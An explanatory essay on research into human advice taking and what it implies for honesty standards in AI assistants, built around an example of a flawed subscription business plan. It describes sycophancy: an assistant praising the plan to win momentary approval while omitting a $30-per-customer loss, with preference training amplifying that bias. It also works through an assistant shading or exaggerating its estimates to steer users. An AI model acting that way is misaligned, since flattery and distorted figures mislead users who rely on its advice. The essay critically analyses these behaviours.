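# What Research on Human Advice Seeking Implies for Honesty Targets in AI Assistants

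## What an honesty target is and how approval enters training

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude for advice about work, money, health and relationships, and the companies that build them must decide how candid the answers should be. An honesty target is a written or trained standard for what an assistant should assert, volunteer, qualify or withhold when a user asks for advice. Companies publish part of that standard. Much of the rest comes from training, in which people, or models standing in for them, compare answers and developers train the assistant to give answers more like the preferred ones. Psychologists were studying how people take advice long before AI assistants existed, and their research can partly address whether the answers preferred in training are the ones people are later glad to have received.

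Suppose a user pastes a business plan into an assistant and asks, "what do you think?" The plan is for a subscription service for household cleaning refills. The prose is clear and the market research is sound, but the forecast assumes that customers stay for two years. In the user's own pilot, reported in an appendix, they stayed four months on average. Winning a customer costs $90 in advertising, and each customer brings in $15 a month after costs. At the pilot's average, the business would lose $30 per customer, and faster growth would increase the total loss. The user has not asked about this and seems not to have noticed it.

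### Three measures of one answer

An assistant could reply that the plan is impressive and suggest a stronger opening paragraph. Or it could put the $30 loss first, show the arithmetic and say what would have to change. Researchers can measure three things about either reply. Momentary approval is the user's or rater's evaluation right after reading the reply, before acting on it. Later endorsement is the user's evaluation after time has passed and, if they acted on the advice, after they have seen what followed. The outcome is what happened to the user as a result of the advice, and researchers have to measure it separately from the user's ratings.

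In the most familiar version of the story, the praise pleases. The user borrows $40,000, spends it on advertising, runs out of money within a year and comes to resent the reply. The criticism would have stung and then earned thanks. Momentary approval favours the praise here, and the other two measures favour the criticism. (A user who wanted to know about flaws might approve of the criticism at once, and then there is no gap to explain.)

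A user's later endorsement can also fail to match the outcome. A user who reads the criticism and drops the plan keeps the money but never sees the business fail, and may go on thinking that an over-cautious assistant talked them out of a good idea. A user who follows the praise and loses the money may blame advertising prices and still remember the encouragement fondly. Luck can also affect the outcome. If a rival went bankrupt and its customers moved across, the flawed plan might succeed and make the praise look wise. The quality of the advice depends on how its results compare with what would have happened under a different answer, and nobody observes that comparison for a single user.

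Some evidence suggests that real users' ratings diverge in this way. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, searched its users' conversations for exchanges that could distort a person's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Among conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, the potentially distorting ones received more approval than the baseline. Approval fell below the baseline when the text suggested that a user had acted on a distorted value judgment or sent a message that Claude drafted. But users who adopted false beliefs and appeared to act on them still rated their conversations favourably. Acting on advice therefore seems to bring some users' ratings closer to how the advice turned out, but not others'. The evidence is indirect, since users who rate conversations may not be typical and the researchers inferred what users had done from what they typed.

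### How choices become behaviour

Preference-based training means training a model towards the answers that people, or models standing in for them, choose over alternatives. It begins with a stock of requests. For each request a model writes two answers, and a rater reads both and picks one. The developer then trains a second model, the preference model or reward model, to predict those picks. Its input is a request with an answer, and its output is a single number, the score r. To connect scores with choices, developers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

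P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of answers A and B, and exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give a probability of one half. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it. During training, an algorithm adjusts the preference model to assign the highest possible probability to the choices raters made.

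Suppose 69 of 100 raters pick the praise for the business plan over the criticism. The best-fitting scores are 0.8 apart, such as 1.2 for the praise and 0.4 for the criticism, because 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)) is about 0.69.

In the last step, optimisation, the assistant writes new answers, the preference model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. At the mathematical optimum, each answer's probability is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β is the weight of the penalty. If β is 0.2 and the starting model gives the praise and the criticism equally often, the praise, which scores 0.8 higher, ends up exp(0.8/0.2), or about 55, times as likely as the criticism. It then makes up about 98% of replies. Real training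 involves many more possible answers and stops short of the optimum, so the figure is only illustrative, but it shows how a preference that 31 raters in 100 did not share can produce nearly uniform behaviour. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train the assistant on the pairs themselves without a separate preference model, but they are based on the same formula.

The formula does not specify who the rater is or when they choose. If the same hundred people chose again after watching the business fail, and 69 of them picked the criticism, the gap would be −0.8 and the same procedure would train the opposite behaviour. Researchers collect hindsight feedback by showing raters real or simulated consequences before asking for a rating. This changes the raters' choices and can leave the rest of the training procedure unchanged.

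People usually choose between answers right after reading them, but who does the choosing varies. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets of human choices and found a weak average lean towards the more validating answer. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena, an open website for comparing models, collects votes from people who bring their own questions. In Community Alignment, a project designed to study diverse values, annotators in five countries chose among four answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the measured preference depends on who chooses, which examples they see and what the instructions ask them to judge.

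A crowdworker playing the author of the business plan has no savings at stake and will never open the business. They can approve of the advice in the moment, but they can't later report how it worked out. A real user could do both, if someone followed up with them.

### Sycophancy and the parts of an honest answer

Sycophancy is agreement, praise or validation given because it pleases the user when correction or qualification is needed. Warranted agreement is not sycophancy, even if it pleases the user. For example, if the pilot customers had stayed for two years, "this is a good plan" could be the right answer.

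Bhattacharjee and colleagues build the same exclusion into a test that uses a language model as a grader. The grader first labels each claim in the user's message as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested among experts, a matter of religion or values, or a personal experience that no outsider can check. It then places the assistant's response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It flags inappropriate agreement only when the response fails to correct a claim that warranted it. Strongly challenging a valid claim is a separate error, called inappropriate pushback. The grader matched the majority label on 275 of 299 examples that three of the researchers had labelled by hand. When a message contains several claims, the most serious assessment decides the label for the whole response, so praise for the market research would not offset failing to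 mention the $30.

The grader sees only the text, so it can establish that the assistant failed to make a needed correction, but not that the assistant agreed *because* agreement pleases. Evidence for that part of the definition has to come from elsewhere, such as experiments that change what training rewards and measure whether agreement changes too.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also list forms of inappropriate agreement, several of which require no false statement. An assistant can omit a relevant concern, agree implicitly by hedging, or match the user's certainty when the evidence is weaker than the user thinks. "Be honest" therefore covers at least four decisions, and an honesty target can be strict about one and lax about another.

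The narrowest of these targets is to avoid saying anything false. A reply that accurately praises the clear prose and sound market research would meet this target while leaving the user just as likely to borrow the $40,000.

An honesty target also requires an assistant to volunteer unwelcome facts. The user asked an open question and did not mention how long customers stay, so the assistant has to judge whether the point matters enough to raise. The target needs some limit here, because every plan has dozens of weaknesses and listing them all would bury the serious one. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions*, a standard proposed by a research organisation, says an assistant should be readier to disagree when the stakes are high, but should hold back where it expects a user to find an intervention preachy, agenda-driven or irrelevant. The assistant's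 prediction of the user's reaction therefore affects what it tells the user. This is reasonable when it stops the assistant from moralising, but risky when it could keep the user from learning about a loss of $30 per customer.

Confidence is a separate matter. A speaker is calibrated when their stated confidence matches how often they are right, so about 80% of the claims they call 80% likely turn out to be true. If the pilot covered only 40 customers, "this business will fail" is too strong a claim, but "there may be some uncertainty around retention" understates the problem. A calibrated speaker would say that the business loses money on every customer if the pilot is representative, that 40 customers is a small sample, and that a longer pilot would help settle the question.

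Tone covers warmth, order and choice of words. The assistant can begin with what works in the plan or with what does not, and can call the forecast "optimistic" or "wrong", while conveying the same facts with the same confidence. Tone is not fully separate from the other decisions, since enough cushioning can hide the message. After reading the reply once, the user should be able to explain to a friend that the plan loses money on each customer. If not, the softening has changed the content. Forethought recommends that the assistant disagree directly and without lecturing, give its reason and move on, and still help if the user wants to proceed, within its rules against causing harm.

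### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

Both companies set out honesty targets in long public documents. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) introduces as a formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI calls the Spec a target for training and evaluation, and does not claim that its models already behave as it describes. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the current version of 29 October 2026, organises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises honesty and transparency as requiring a model to give a truthful account of its knowledge, actions and uncertainty. Supporting human agency means leaving people better able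 to understand their situation and make their own choices.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two earlier changes related to agreement. In October 2025, the company added examples of the model responding to users who are in distress or voice ungrounded beliefs. In these examples, the model acknowledges the users' feelings without reinforcing the inaccurate ideas. In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, which would include the two-year assumption in the business plan.

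The October 2026 text also covers users' longer-term interests, in a passage that the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. OpenAI writes that a model which follows instructions only literally, or "optimizes for immediate approval", falls short where people need it most. The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more deliberately. OpenAI's example is a user who might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this possibility and help the user think it over, but it should not act on a guess about what the user will decide as if the user had already decided.

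Anthropic's counterpart is a constitution for Claude, released in January 2026. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the text directly in training, including to generate synthetic data and rank responses. A written standard can thus replace some of the choices human raters would otherwise make.

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it wants a model that is exceptionally helpful while also being honest, thoughtful and caring about the world. It also wants Claude to avoid deceptive actions, and compares the model to a person with good values who is very good at their job. Azar describes the document as a shift from rigid rules to reasoning from principles, which would leave Claude to work out how honesty applies to a case like the business plan.

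## Judge-advisor experiments on how far people follow advice

A user who reads about the $30 loss may still give it little weight. Psychologists have measured how far people move towards an opinion that differs from their own, mostly with numerical estimates, which make the movement easy to measure. Their standard tool is the judge-advisor system, an experiment in which a person (the judge) makes an estimate, receives another person's estimate (the advice) and may then revise their own. *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995) introduced the framework, which separates the person who must decide from the person who only advises.

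*Advice taking when the stakes are high* (Løhre and Halkjelsvik, 2024) treats a judge-advisor experiment from *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) as typical of the field. Undergraduates answered 15 questions about historical dates, such as the year the Dead Sea Scrolls were discovered. They then saw someone else's estimate for each question and gave a final answer. They earned 12 shekels (about $3.60) for taking part and one more shekel for each estimate that was more accurate than average. They received the advice whether or not they wanted it, and they could not talk to the advisor.

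The usual measure of influence is the weight of advice, the fraction of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the judge moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight is 0 if the judge ignores the advice and 1 if the judge adopts it outright. If the first estimate is 100, the advice is 160 and the final answer is 120, the judge has moved 20 of a possible 60, so the weight is 0.33. If the true value is 140, the first estimate was off by 40, and the advice and the final answer were each off by 20. The simple average of the first estimate and the advice, 130, would have been off by only 10.

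The average does well here because the truth lies between the two estimates, so their errors partly cancel. If the true value were 180, both estimates would be too low, and the average would be off by 50 while the advice would be off by only 20. Judges don't know whether the truth lies between the estimates, so researchers compare weights and errors over many questions.

Egocentric discounting is the tendency to give one's own opinion more weight than its accuracy relative to the advice warrants. An advice weight of 0.33 is not enough to show egocentric discounting, because a judge who knows much more than the advisor should stay close to their own first estimate.

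### How far people move

Early experiments found that people moved their estimates only slightly toward the advice they received. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, trace the weight of advice measure to a study by Harvey and Fischer, who asked people to estimate the number of infected cattle in Britain from a map. Across three experiments, the weight mostly stayed between 0.2 and 0.3.

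*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 346 effect sizes from 129 independent datasets, covering 17,296 people. On average, judges moved 39% of the way towards the advice. What they heard about the advisor mattered most. They moved 32% of the way when the description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. The evidence that judges distinguish low-quality advisors from neutrally described ones is shaky, because one of the paper's statistical models separates the two but its discussion treats them as the same.

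The true average may be lower than 39%. Bailey and colleagues found signs that studies with low weights were missing from the published record, and correcting for this lowered the figure for well-regarded advisors from 48% to 41%. Researchers also usually record a judge who moves away from the advice as a zero, which raises the average. Age, gender and the individualism of a country's culture did not predict how much weight people gave advice. However, *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* compared Chinese and German participants directly and found that the Chinese participants took more advice, mainly because they averaged more often, though they still used less of it than they should have.

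The 39% average may not describe the typical person, because some people ignore advice and others adopt it fully. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, describe a two-step process in which judges first decide whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise, and only those who compromise then choose a weight between 0 and 1. In the data they reanalysed, weights clustered at 0, at 1 and in the middle. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, applied this kind of model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but studies and participants varied a great deal. In some studies, judges declined advice more often than they compromised.

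If 35 of 100 users ignore the advice, 52 move exactly halfway toward it and 13 adopt it fully, the average weight they give it is 39%, even though none of them moved 39% of the way.

Most of these studies paid students small sums to answer questions they had no reason to care about. Løhre and Halkjelsvik studied a setting with more at stake, the Norwegian television show *Alle mot 1*. A contestant estimates odd quantities, such as how far a cow walks in 24 hours, and wins a round by coming closer than the average estimate of viewers playing along on an app. Three times per show, the contestant can ask for another estimate, once from friends or family, once from celebrities in the studio and once from app players in their hometown. By the last round, contestants had an average of about one month's median Norwegian salary at stake.

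Across 144 usable pieces of advice from 49 contestants, the average weight was 0.58. Contestants adopted the advice outright 22% of the time and rejected it 12% of the time. In the laboratory studies that Løhre and Halkjelsvik cite for comparison, judges adopted advice 2% to 13% of the time and rejected it 25% to 60% of the time.

Within the show, the weight contestants gave advice was unrelated to the amount at stake in the final round, which is evidence against money as the explanation. Unlike laboratory judges, contestants had asked for the advice, faced an audience, and often sat in the same room as the advisors, where a flat rejection might look rude. Løhre and Halkjelsvik checked whether choosing when to ask explained the result. The weight was no higher in early rounds, when contestants could save their requests for hard questions, than in the last rounds, when most were using up what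 they had left. The other explanations remain open. The study does show that the 39% weight does not hold in every setting, and users of an assistant resemble the contestants in at least one respect, since they ask for the advice.

### The best weight depends on relative accuracy

Researchers often treat 50% as the rational weight for advice and call anything lower discounting. A short calculation yields this benchmark and also shows when it is wrong.

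Suppose the judge's errors and the advisor's errors each average out to zero over many questions, so neither person is biased, and suppose the errors are independent. Each person's error variance is then their average squared error. If the judge gives the advice a weight w, the final error is (1 − w) times the judge's own error plus w times the advisor's. Squaring this and averaging over many questions removes the cross-term, because independent errors that average zero cancel when multiplied together. What remains is:

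average squared error = (1 − w)² × own variance + w² × advice variance

Raising w shrinks the part of the error that comes from the judge and increases the part that comes from the advisor. The total is smallest where the two changes balance, which is where (1 − w) × own variance equals w × advice variance. Rearranging gives:

best weight = own variance / (own variance + advice variance)

*The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) derives the same formula by finding the true value that makes the two estimates most likely. In the paper's example, the judge's error variance is 3 units and the advisor's is 1, so the best weight on the advice is 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. If the variances were swapped, it would be 25%. It is 50% only when the variances are equal. The formula never gives exactly 0 or 1, since even a much worse advisor's independent estimate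 contains some information.

Judges have to guess at the variances, and a bad guess can make their final answer less accurate than simple averaging would. If the judge and advisor are equally accurate but the judge believes the advisor's error variance is three times as large, the judge will give the advice a weight of 25%. With each variance set at 1, the final answer then has an error variance of 0.625, compared with 0.5 for a plain average. Bednarik and Schultze conclude that averaging is better when differences in ability are small or hard to detect, and that weighting is better when the judge has at least a rough idea of who is more accurate.

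Combining advice with one's own estimate also works better when the two have independent errors. On the game show, the contestant and the advisors erred in the same direction in 117 of 147 cases, so averaging their estimates could cancel very little of the error. Contestants would have done about equally well by ignoring the advice, adopting it or splitting the difference. An assistant that has absorbed a user's assumptions from the conversation might have the same problem. If it bases its forecast on the two-year retention figure from the business plan, its agreement with the plan's forecast is almost no evidence that either is right.

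### Why people stay close to their own opinion

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, argues that judges discount advice because they can recall the reasons for their own estimate but see only the advisor's conclusion, so their own estimate seems better supported. If so, judges who know more should discount advice more, because they can recall more support for their own view. Yaniv divided 30 students by the accuracy of their first estimates of historical dates. The more accurate half gave advice a weight of 0.20, and the less accurate half gave it 0.33.

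The prediction held, but it also follows from other accounts, since accurate judges have good reason to trust themselves. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018) tried to test the explanation more directly in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*. If people discount advice because they construct reasons for their own answer after the fact, hurrying them should leave less time for this and make them more receptive. Time pressure did not reduce the discounting. Trouche and colleagues conclude that biased access to reasons is an unlikely explanation, and that none of the established accounts of the immediate mental process fits their results.

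Another possible explanation is anchoring, in which people start from their first estimate and adjust too little, whatever the source of the new figure. If anchoring were the only cause, the effect should depend on the judge having committed to a number. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) asked some participants to weigh opinions from their own perspective and others from another person's. Those who took another person's perspective weighted the opinions more equally and gave more accurate estimates. The pattern was similar in a study that never asked for a first estimate, which suggests that stating a number is not essential to the effect. People may still anchor on an opinion they have formed privately.

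The distance between the advice and the judge's own opinion also matters. Yaniv gave judges estimates of historical dates that were, on average, about 24, 50 or 94 years from their own. The more knowledgeable judges gave near advice a weight of 0.33, which fell to 0.27 and then 0.17 as the distance grew. The less knowledgeable judges showed no such decline in that study. Yaniv and Milyavsky, in *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, found that judges with several advisors tended to ignore the opinions furthest from their own. Dropping opinions far from the group's consensus can improve accuracy, but these judges measured distance from their own opinion instead.

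Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, ran six experiments with finer gradations of distance. Judges gave little weight to very distant advice and also to very close advice, where many saw no need to change anything. The number of units people moved kept rising with distance, even as the fraction of the distance they moved fell. Close advice also made judges more confident in their answer, even when they did not change it.

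Finally, people may discount advice because some advisors are careless or have something to gain. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that judges revise an advisor's reputation asymmetrically, so a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. In an experiment in Jaquiery's thesis chapter, *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a computer generated advice for two advisors in the same way, but the instructions said that one always gave the best advice it could and the other sometimes misled. Even when participants rated the advice as honest, they gave the first advisor a weight of 0.67 and the second 0.48. The final sample had only 17 people, although the result repeated that of an earlier study with the same design. Watson and Morgan, in *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information*, found that competition between two players encouraged dishonest advice and also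 reduced its influence.

These explanations are compatible, and the evidence does not show how much each contributes. If users discount an assistant's advice because they don't know its reasons, giving the reasons should help. More reasons may not help much if users suspect its motives, but a record of reliable advice might.

### Whether discounting is a mistake

In Yaniv's experiment, judges and advisors came from the same student population and were about equally accurate, with the advisors slightly ahead. Judges gave the advice too little weight: 0.27, while the best weight, which Yaniv calculated afterwards from the true answers, averaged 0.44.

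Giving the advice too little weight added little error, though. Using the advice cut the average error from 56 years to 45, and raising every weight by the missing 0.17 would have cut it by only another 3% to 6%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The formula for average squared error helps explain why. If the judge and advisor are equally accurate, with independent errors that each have a variance of 1, the lowest possible average squared error is 0.5. A judge who gives the advice a weight of 39% gets 0.524, which makes the typical error only about 2% larger than the minimum.

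Underweighting advice loses more accuracy when the advisor is much better than the judge. With Bednarik and Schultze's variances of 3 for the judge and 1 for the advisor, the ideal weight of 75% leaves an error variance of 0.75. A weight of 39% leaves about 1.27, which makes the typical error 30% larger than at the ideal weight, and simply adopting the advice would have done better. The averages in the meta-analysis suggest that people do underweight good advice. Judges gave an average weight of 48% to advisors whom the experimenters had presented as good, which would be correct for an advisor slightly less accurate than the judge.

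Jaquiery objects that researchers who call this discounting suboptimal are taking a narrow view. Trusting too much can harm people in everyday life, and the judges in these experiments may bring in habits that work there. Trouche and colleagues similarly argue that caution is sensible because a speaker's interests rarely match the listener's perfectly. This explains why sensible people might discount harmless advice in a laboratory, but it does not make the discounting accurate once there is good evidence that a particular advisor is competent and honest.

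How much weight a user should give an assistant's advice therefore depends on the question. A user who asks about the tax treatment of a loan probably knows far less than the assistant and loses a lot by moving only 39% of the way toward its answer. A user who asks whether a business partner will keep a promise has years of evidence that the assistant lacks, so 39% may be too much. An honesty target of simply getting users to follow advice more would be wrong for the second case.

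### How sure the advisor sounds

Judges seldom know an advisor's error variance, so they look for signs of it, such as confidence. Price and Stone (2004) asked people to evaluate two hypothetical financial advisors who had estimated the probability that various stocks would rise. One gave moderate probabilities that matched how often the stocks rose. The other gave more extreme probabilities and was overconfident. Participants tended to prefer the overconfident advisor, which Price and Stone attributed to a "confidence heuristic", a habit of reading confidence as a sign of knowledge. Ruscio (2000) reports a related concern about the courts, citing earlier research that found confident testimony may sway a judge or jury more, whether or not it is valid.

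An assistant that learned from such preferences would learn to overstate its confidence. Gaertig and Simmons (2018) give some reason to think this isn't inevitable. In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, they separated the advisor's confidence from the certainty of the advice. An advisor who opens with "I'm not sure" sounds hesitant, but an advisor can also give uncertain advice confidently, for example by stating firmly that an outcome has a 60% chance. Participants rated confident advisors more highly, but they did not rate advisors lower for giving a range, a numerical probability or a statement that one outcome was more likely than another. When choosing between two advisors, they more often picked the one whose advice acknowledged uncertainty.

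The two findings can be reconciled. Price and Stone's participants compared two advisors who both gave probabilities, and favoured the one whose probabilities were more extreme. Gaertig and Simmons's participants did not penalise an advisor for using probabilities. Users may therefore accept "about 60%" as good advice and still prefer an advisor who says 90%, especially if they never find out how often either was right.

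There is little evidence from other settings. Bailey and colleagues found too few judge-advisor studies with data on advisor confidence to analyse it. On the Norwegian game show, contestants gave somewhat less weight to advisors who described their estimate as a guess or a gut feeling, but the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

These results suggest that, for the business plan, the assistant would do better to tie its uncertainty to the small pilot, where the user can do something about it, than to open with a hesitant phrase such as "I may be wrong, but". Gaertig and Simmons's evidence suggests that this need not reduce trust in the assistant.

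### Shading and exaggerating

If people tend to discount advice that conflicts with their own view, an assistant might move its estimate closer to the user's to seem agreeable, or exaggerate its own estimate to make up for the discounting.

If a user's first estimate is 100, an assistant's honest estimate is 160, and the user gives advice a weight of 39%, the user moves to 123.4. If the assistant instead shades its answer halfway toward the user's and says 130, the user moves 39% of 30, or 11.7, and ends at 111.7. That is 19.5% of the way to the assistant's honest estimate, because the user discounts a correction the assistant has already halved.

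People would have to double the weight they give advice, to 78%, when it is closer to their own estimate to make up for the loss from shading. None of Yaniv's results come close to that, and Schultze and colleagues found that people often give very close advice no weight at all. Their finding about confidence also suggests that a user who hears 130 may take it as rough confirmation of 100 and become surer of a figure that the assistant considers badly wrong.

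To bring the user all the way to 160 by exaggerating, the assistant would have to say about 254 (100 + 60/0.39). The assistant does not believe that number, so saying it would be a lie, even with good intentions.

Exaggeration may also fail. If a knowledgeable user's weight on advice fell from 0.27 to 0.17 as the advice moved from 160 to 254, in line with Yaniv's figures for intermediate and far advice, the honest answer of 160 would bring that user to about 116 and the exaggerated answer of 254 to about 126. The user would still be far short of 160, but closer than the honest answer would bring them. This fits the finding that the absolute shift in people's estimates keeps growing as advice gets further from their own. The case against exaggeration therefore can't rest on the claim that it never works.

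A stronger practical objection is that the average combines different kinds of responses. The table shows the 100 imagined users from earlier, assuming they respond the same way to all three answers.

| The assistant says | 35 users ignore it | 52 users go halfway | 13 users adopt it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 (shaded) | 100 | 115 | 130 | 111.7 |
| 160 (honest) | 100 | 130 | 160 | 123.4 |
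| 254 (exaggerated) | 100 | 177 | 254 | about 160 |

Exaggeration produces the intended average, but no user ends up at 160. The 13 users who trusted the assistant completely end up 94 units from its honest estimate, further away than those who ignored it. Under the honest policy, those 13 would have matched that estimate exactly.

People also use an assistant repeatedly, and those who notice the inflated figures would have reason to discount them more. If their weight fell to 25%, the assistant would need to say 340 to achieve the same effect. Yaniv and Kleinberger's results suggest that the lost reputation would be hard to regain. An honest assistant can still increase its influence somewhat by saying where its figure comes from and how accurate such figures have been. In Bailey and colleagues' averages, advice with a favourable description received 11 percentage points more weight than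 advice with a neutral one. That would be enough to move this user from about 122 to about 129, though the favourable description would have to be accurate.

### What numerical estimates leave out

The business plan's forecast of how long customers will stay fits the judge-advisor format. The user expects 24 months, and the assistant estimates four, based on the pilot. A user who gives this advice a weight of 39%, the average in these experiments, revises the forecast to about 16 months. Each customer brings in $15 a month and costs $90 to win, so the business breaks even at six months, and at 16 it still appears to earn about $150 per customer. The decision to borrow $40,000 therefore doesn't change. To bring the forecast down to break-even, the user would have to give the advice a weight of 90%.

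Averaging is also the wrong model for that disagreement. The 24 months is an assumption, while the four months was measured, though from a small sample. A sensible user would ask why the two figures differ, but the weight of advice does not capture such questions. It also does not cover advice that introduces an option the person had not considered, such as running a longer pilot before borrowing.

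Personal questions often have no true value to score an answer against. Bailey and colleagues found that, when advisors were described neutrally, people moved 55% of the way toward the advice on subjective or uncertain estimates and 35% on objective ones. But the subjective tasks were things like forecasting stocks and rating services, not deciding whether to leave a job or a marriage. Criticism of people's own work can also threaten their opinion of themselves in a way that a wrong guess about a historical date does not.

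The social setting also differs. In 111 of the 129 samples in the meta-analysis, judges dealt with their advisors through a computer, usually anonymously, and in only two did they meet face to face. This makes the experiments more like using an assistant than like talking to a friend. But most judges saw only a number, while an assistant gives its reasons and can answer objections. How often people follow AI advice needs to be tested directly. In one early comparison, Pálfi and colleagues found that British general practitioners gave a cancer-risk calculator about as much weight as their own judgment when assessing hypothetical patients.

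The weight of advice measures what people do with advice within a few minutes of receiving it. It doesn't show whether they liked the advice at the time, since a judge can resent a figure and still use it, or whether they were later glad of it. It can also miss delayed benefits. *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025) reports three experiments in which advice on some estimates improved people's first estimates on later questions of the same kind, particularly when the advice was accurate. By this measure, a founder who rejects criticism of one plan but runs a longer pilot before writing the next would count as having ignored the advice.

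## Surveys, field studies and usage records on why people ask

Unlike most judges in the advice experiments, a user who pastes a business plan into an assistant has chosen to ask. They may want someone to find the errors before they borrow $40,000. They may have signed the loan last week and want to hear that it was sensible, or want something to show a sceptical spouse. The plan's loss of $30 per customer matters in every case, but some users would be less glad than others to hear about it.

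### What people hope to get from advice

Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking advice*, inferred people's reasons from their behaviour. They gave participants a low, medium or high level of training on a judgment task, then stopped giving feedback and made advice available. Even experienced participants took some advice from novices, which suggested that people are reluctant to reject help outright. Everyone took more advice from advisors with more experience than their own, as people should if they want better judgments. The third reason Harvey and Fischer give is sharing responsibility. The judgments in their task varied in importance, and people who want to share the blame have more to gain from taking advice when an error would be more serious.

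The other two reasons can explain why people ask for advice, whereas reluctance to reject help explains only why they take it once someone offers. Accountants working on complex audits, for example, tend to seek advice partly to make their decisions easier to justify, according to a 1997 study by Kennedy, Kleinmuntz and Peecher.

Someone who has already reached a view may ask in order to test it or to hear it confirmed. Hütter and Ache (2016), in *Seeking advice*, tried to tell these motives apart. Participants estimated the calories in a dish and saw one other person's estimate, either close to their own or far from it. They could then view as many more estimates as they liked before answering again. Hütter and Ache reasoned that people who wanted confirmation would view more estimates after a close opinion, and people who wanted information would view more after a distant one. Participants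 viewed more estimates after a distant opinion than after a close one, 8.8 versus 7.3 in one experiment and 10.7 versus 9.8 in another.

People may keep asking after a disagreement because they want information or because they want someone to agree with them. In the experiment with the larger difference, later advisors gave much the same figure as the first, so none agreed with the participants, who moved 40% of the way towards the distant advice. That looks more like a search for information. But few people take pride in how well they estimate the calories in a plate of fish pasta, and a founder asking about their own plan may behave differently. Participants were also more confident after hearing opinions close to their own, so they gained reassurance even if they had not sought it.

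People also use advice to manage how they look to others. Du, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Individuals Adjust Their Degree of Advice Taking to Impress Others*, had students read about a job applicant who either adopted or ignored an advisor's estimates. On seven-point scales, students rated the applicant who adopted the advice 5.2 for warmth and 2.6 for competence, and the applicant who ignored it 3.4 for warmth and 5.3 for competence. Students who imagined being the applicant expected others to see them similarly. In later studies, participants relied on advice more when they wanted to seem warm and less when they wanted to seem competent. These experiments studied taking advice, and people's motives for asking may differ.

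Emotional support is harder to isolate because people often want it together with advice. Anthropic studied about 4.5 million Claude conversations from April 2025, looking for counselling, coaching, companionship and similar uses. The *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) reports that in every such category except sexual roleplay, most conversations also counted as personal advice. One conversation about trouble at work might cover how to handle a colleague, how to get promoted and whether the user is burning out. Human raters found it hard to agree on a single topic for each conversation, so Anthropic allowed several labels.

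A person who wants support may not welcome advice, even if they respond to it politely. Du and colleagues, citing the communication researchers Goldsmith and Fitch, note that people may take advice to avoid damaging a relationship. A friend who sees their suggestion accepted therefore can't be sure it was wanted. None of the studies varied the order of comfort and advice, so they don't show whether an advisor should offer comfort first. But the overlap in the Claude conversations suggests that an assistant will often need to provide both.

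### Consulting others and confidence

Talking a decision over can make people more confident in it without making them right more often. Heath and Gonzalez (1995), in *Interaction with others increases decision confidence*, studied people who discussed a decision with others and then made it alone. When people predicted sports results, discussion raised their confidence but improved neither their accuracy nor how well their confidence matched it.

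Heath and Gonzalez then looked at how people responded to disagreement. Someone who is collecting information should change their mind, or at least lose some confidence, after hearing good objections. In dilemmas about taking risks, people did little of either. Even when all their discussion partners disagreed with them, they often didn't adjust.

Heath and Gonzalez propose that conversation makes people explain their choice, and that explaining it makes the choice seem better supported. They call this "rationale construction". In a preliminary test, people who built a case for their position without talking to anyone also became more confident. If the same thing happens with assistants, a founder could become more confident while typing out why their plan will work, before the assistant replies.

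Advice made Yaniv's students more accurate, but they could average it with their own estimates. People can't average two opposing choices, and they spend part of a discussion defending their own choice.

Later work suggests that the effect depends on what the advisor says. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* describes experiments that varied the advisor's quality and measured how far the advice agreed with the person's first opinion. Advice sometimes improved accuracy or reduced overconfidence, and sometimes did the opposite. Agreement was a particular danger because people are usually overconfident to begin with. Groups can be overconfident too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Two Heads Are Not Always Better Than One* describes research by Minson in which people working in pairs gave outside opinions too little weight, and their estimates would have been significantly more accurate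 if they had yielded more.

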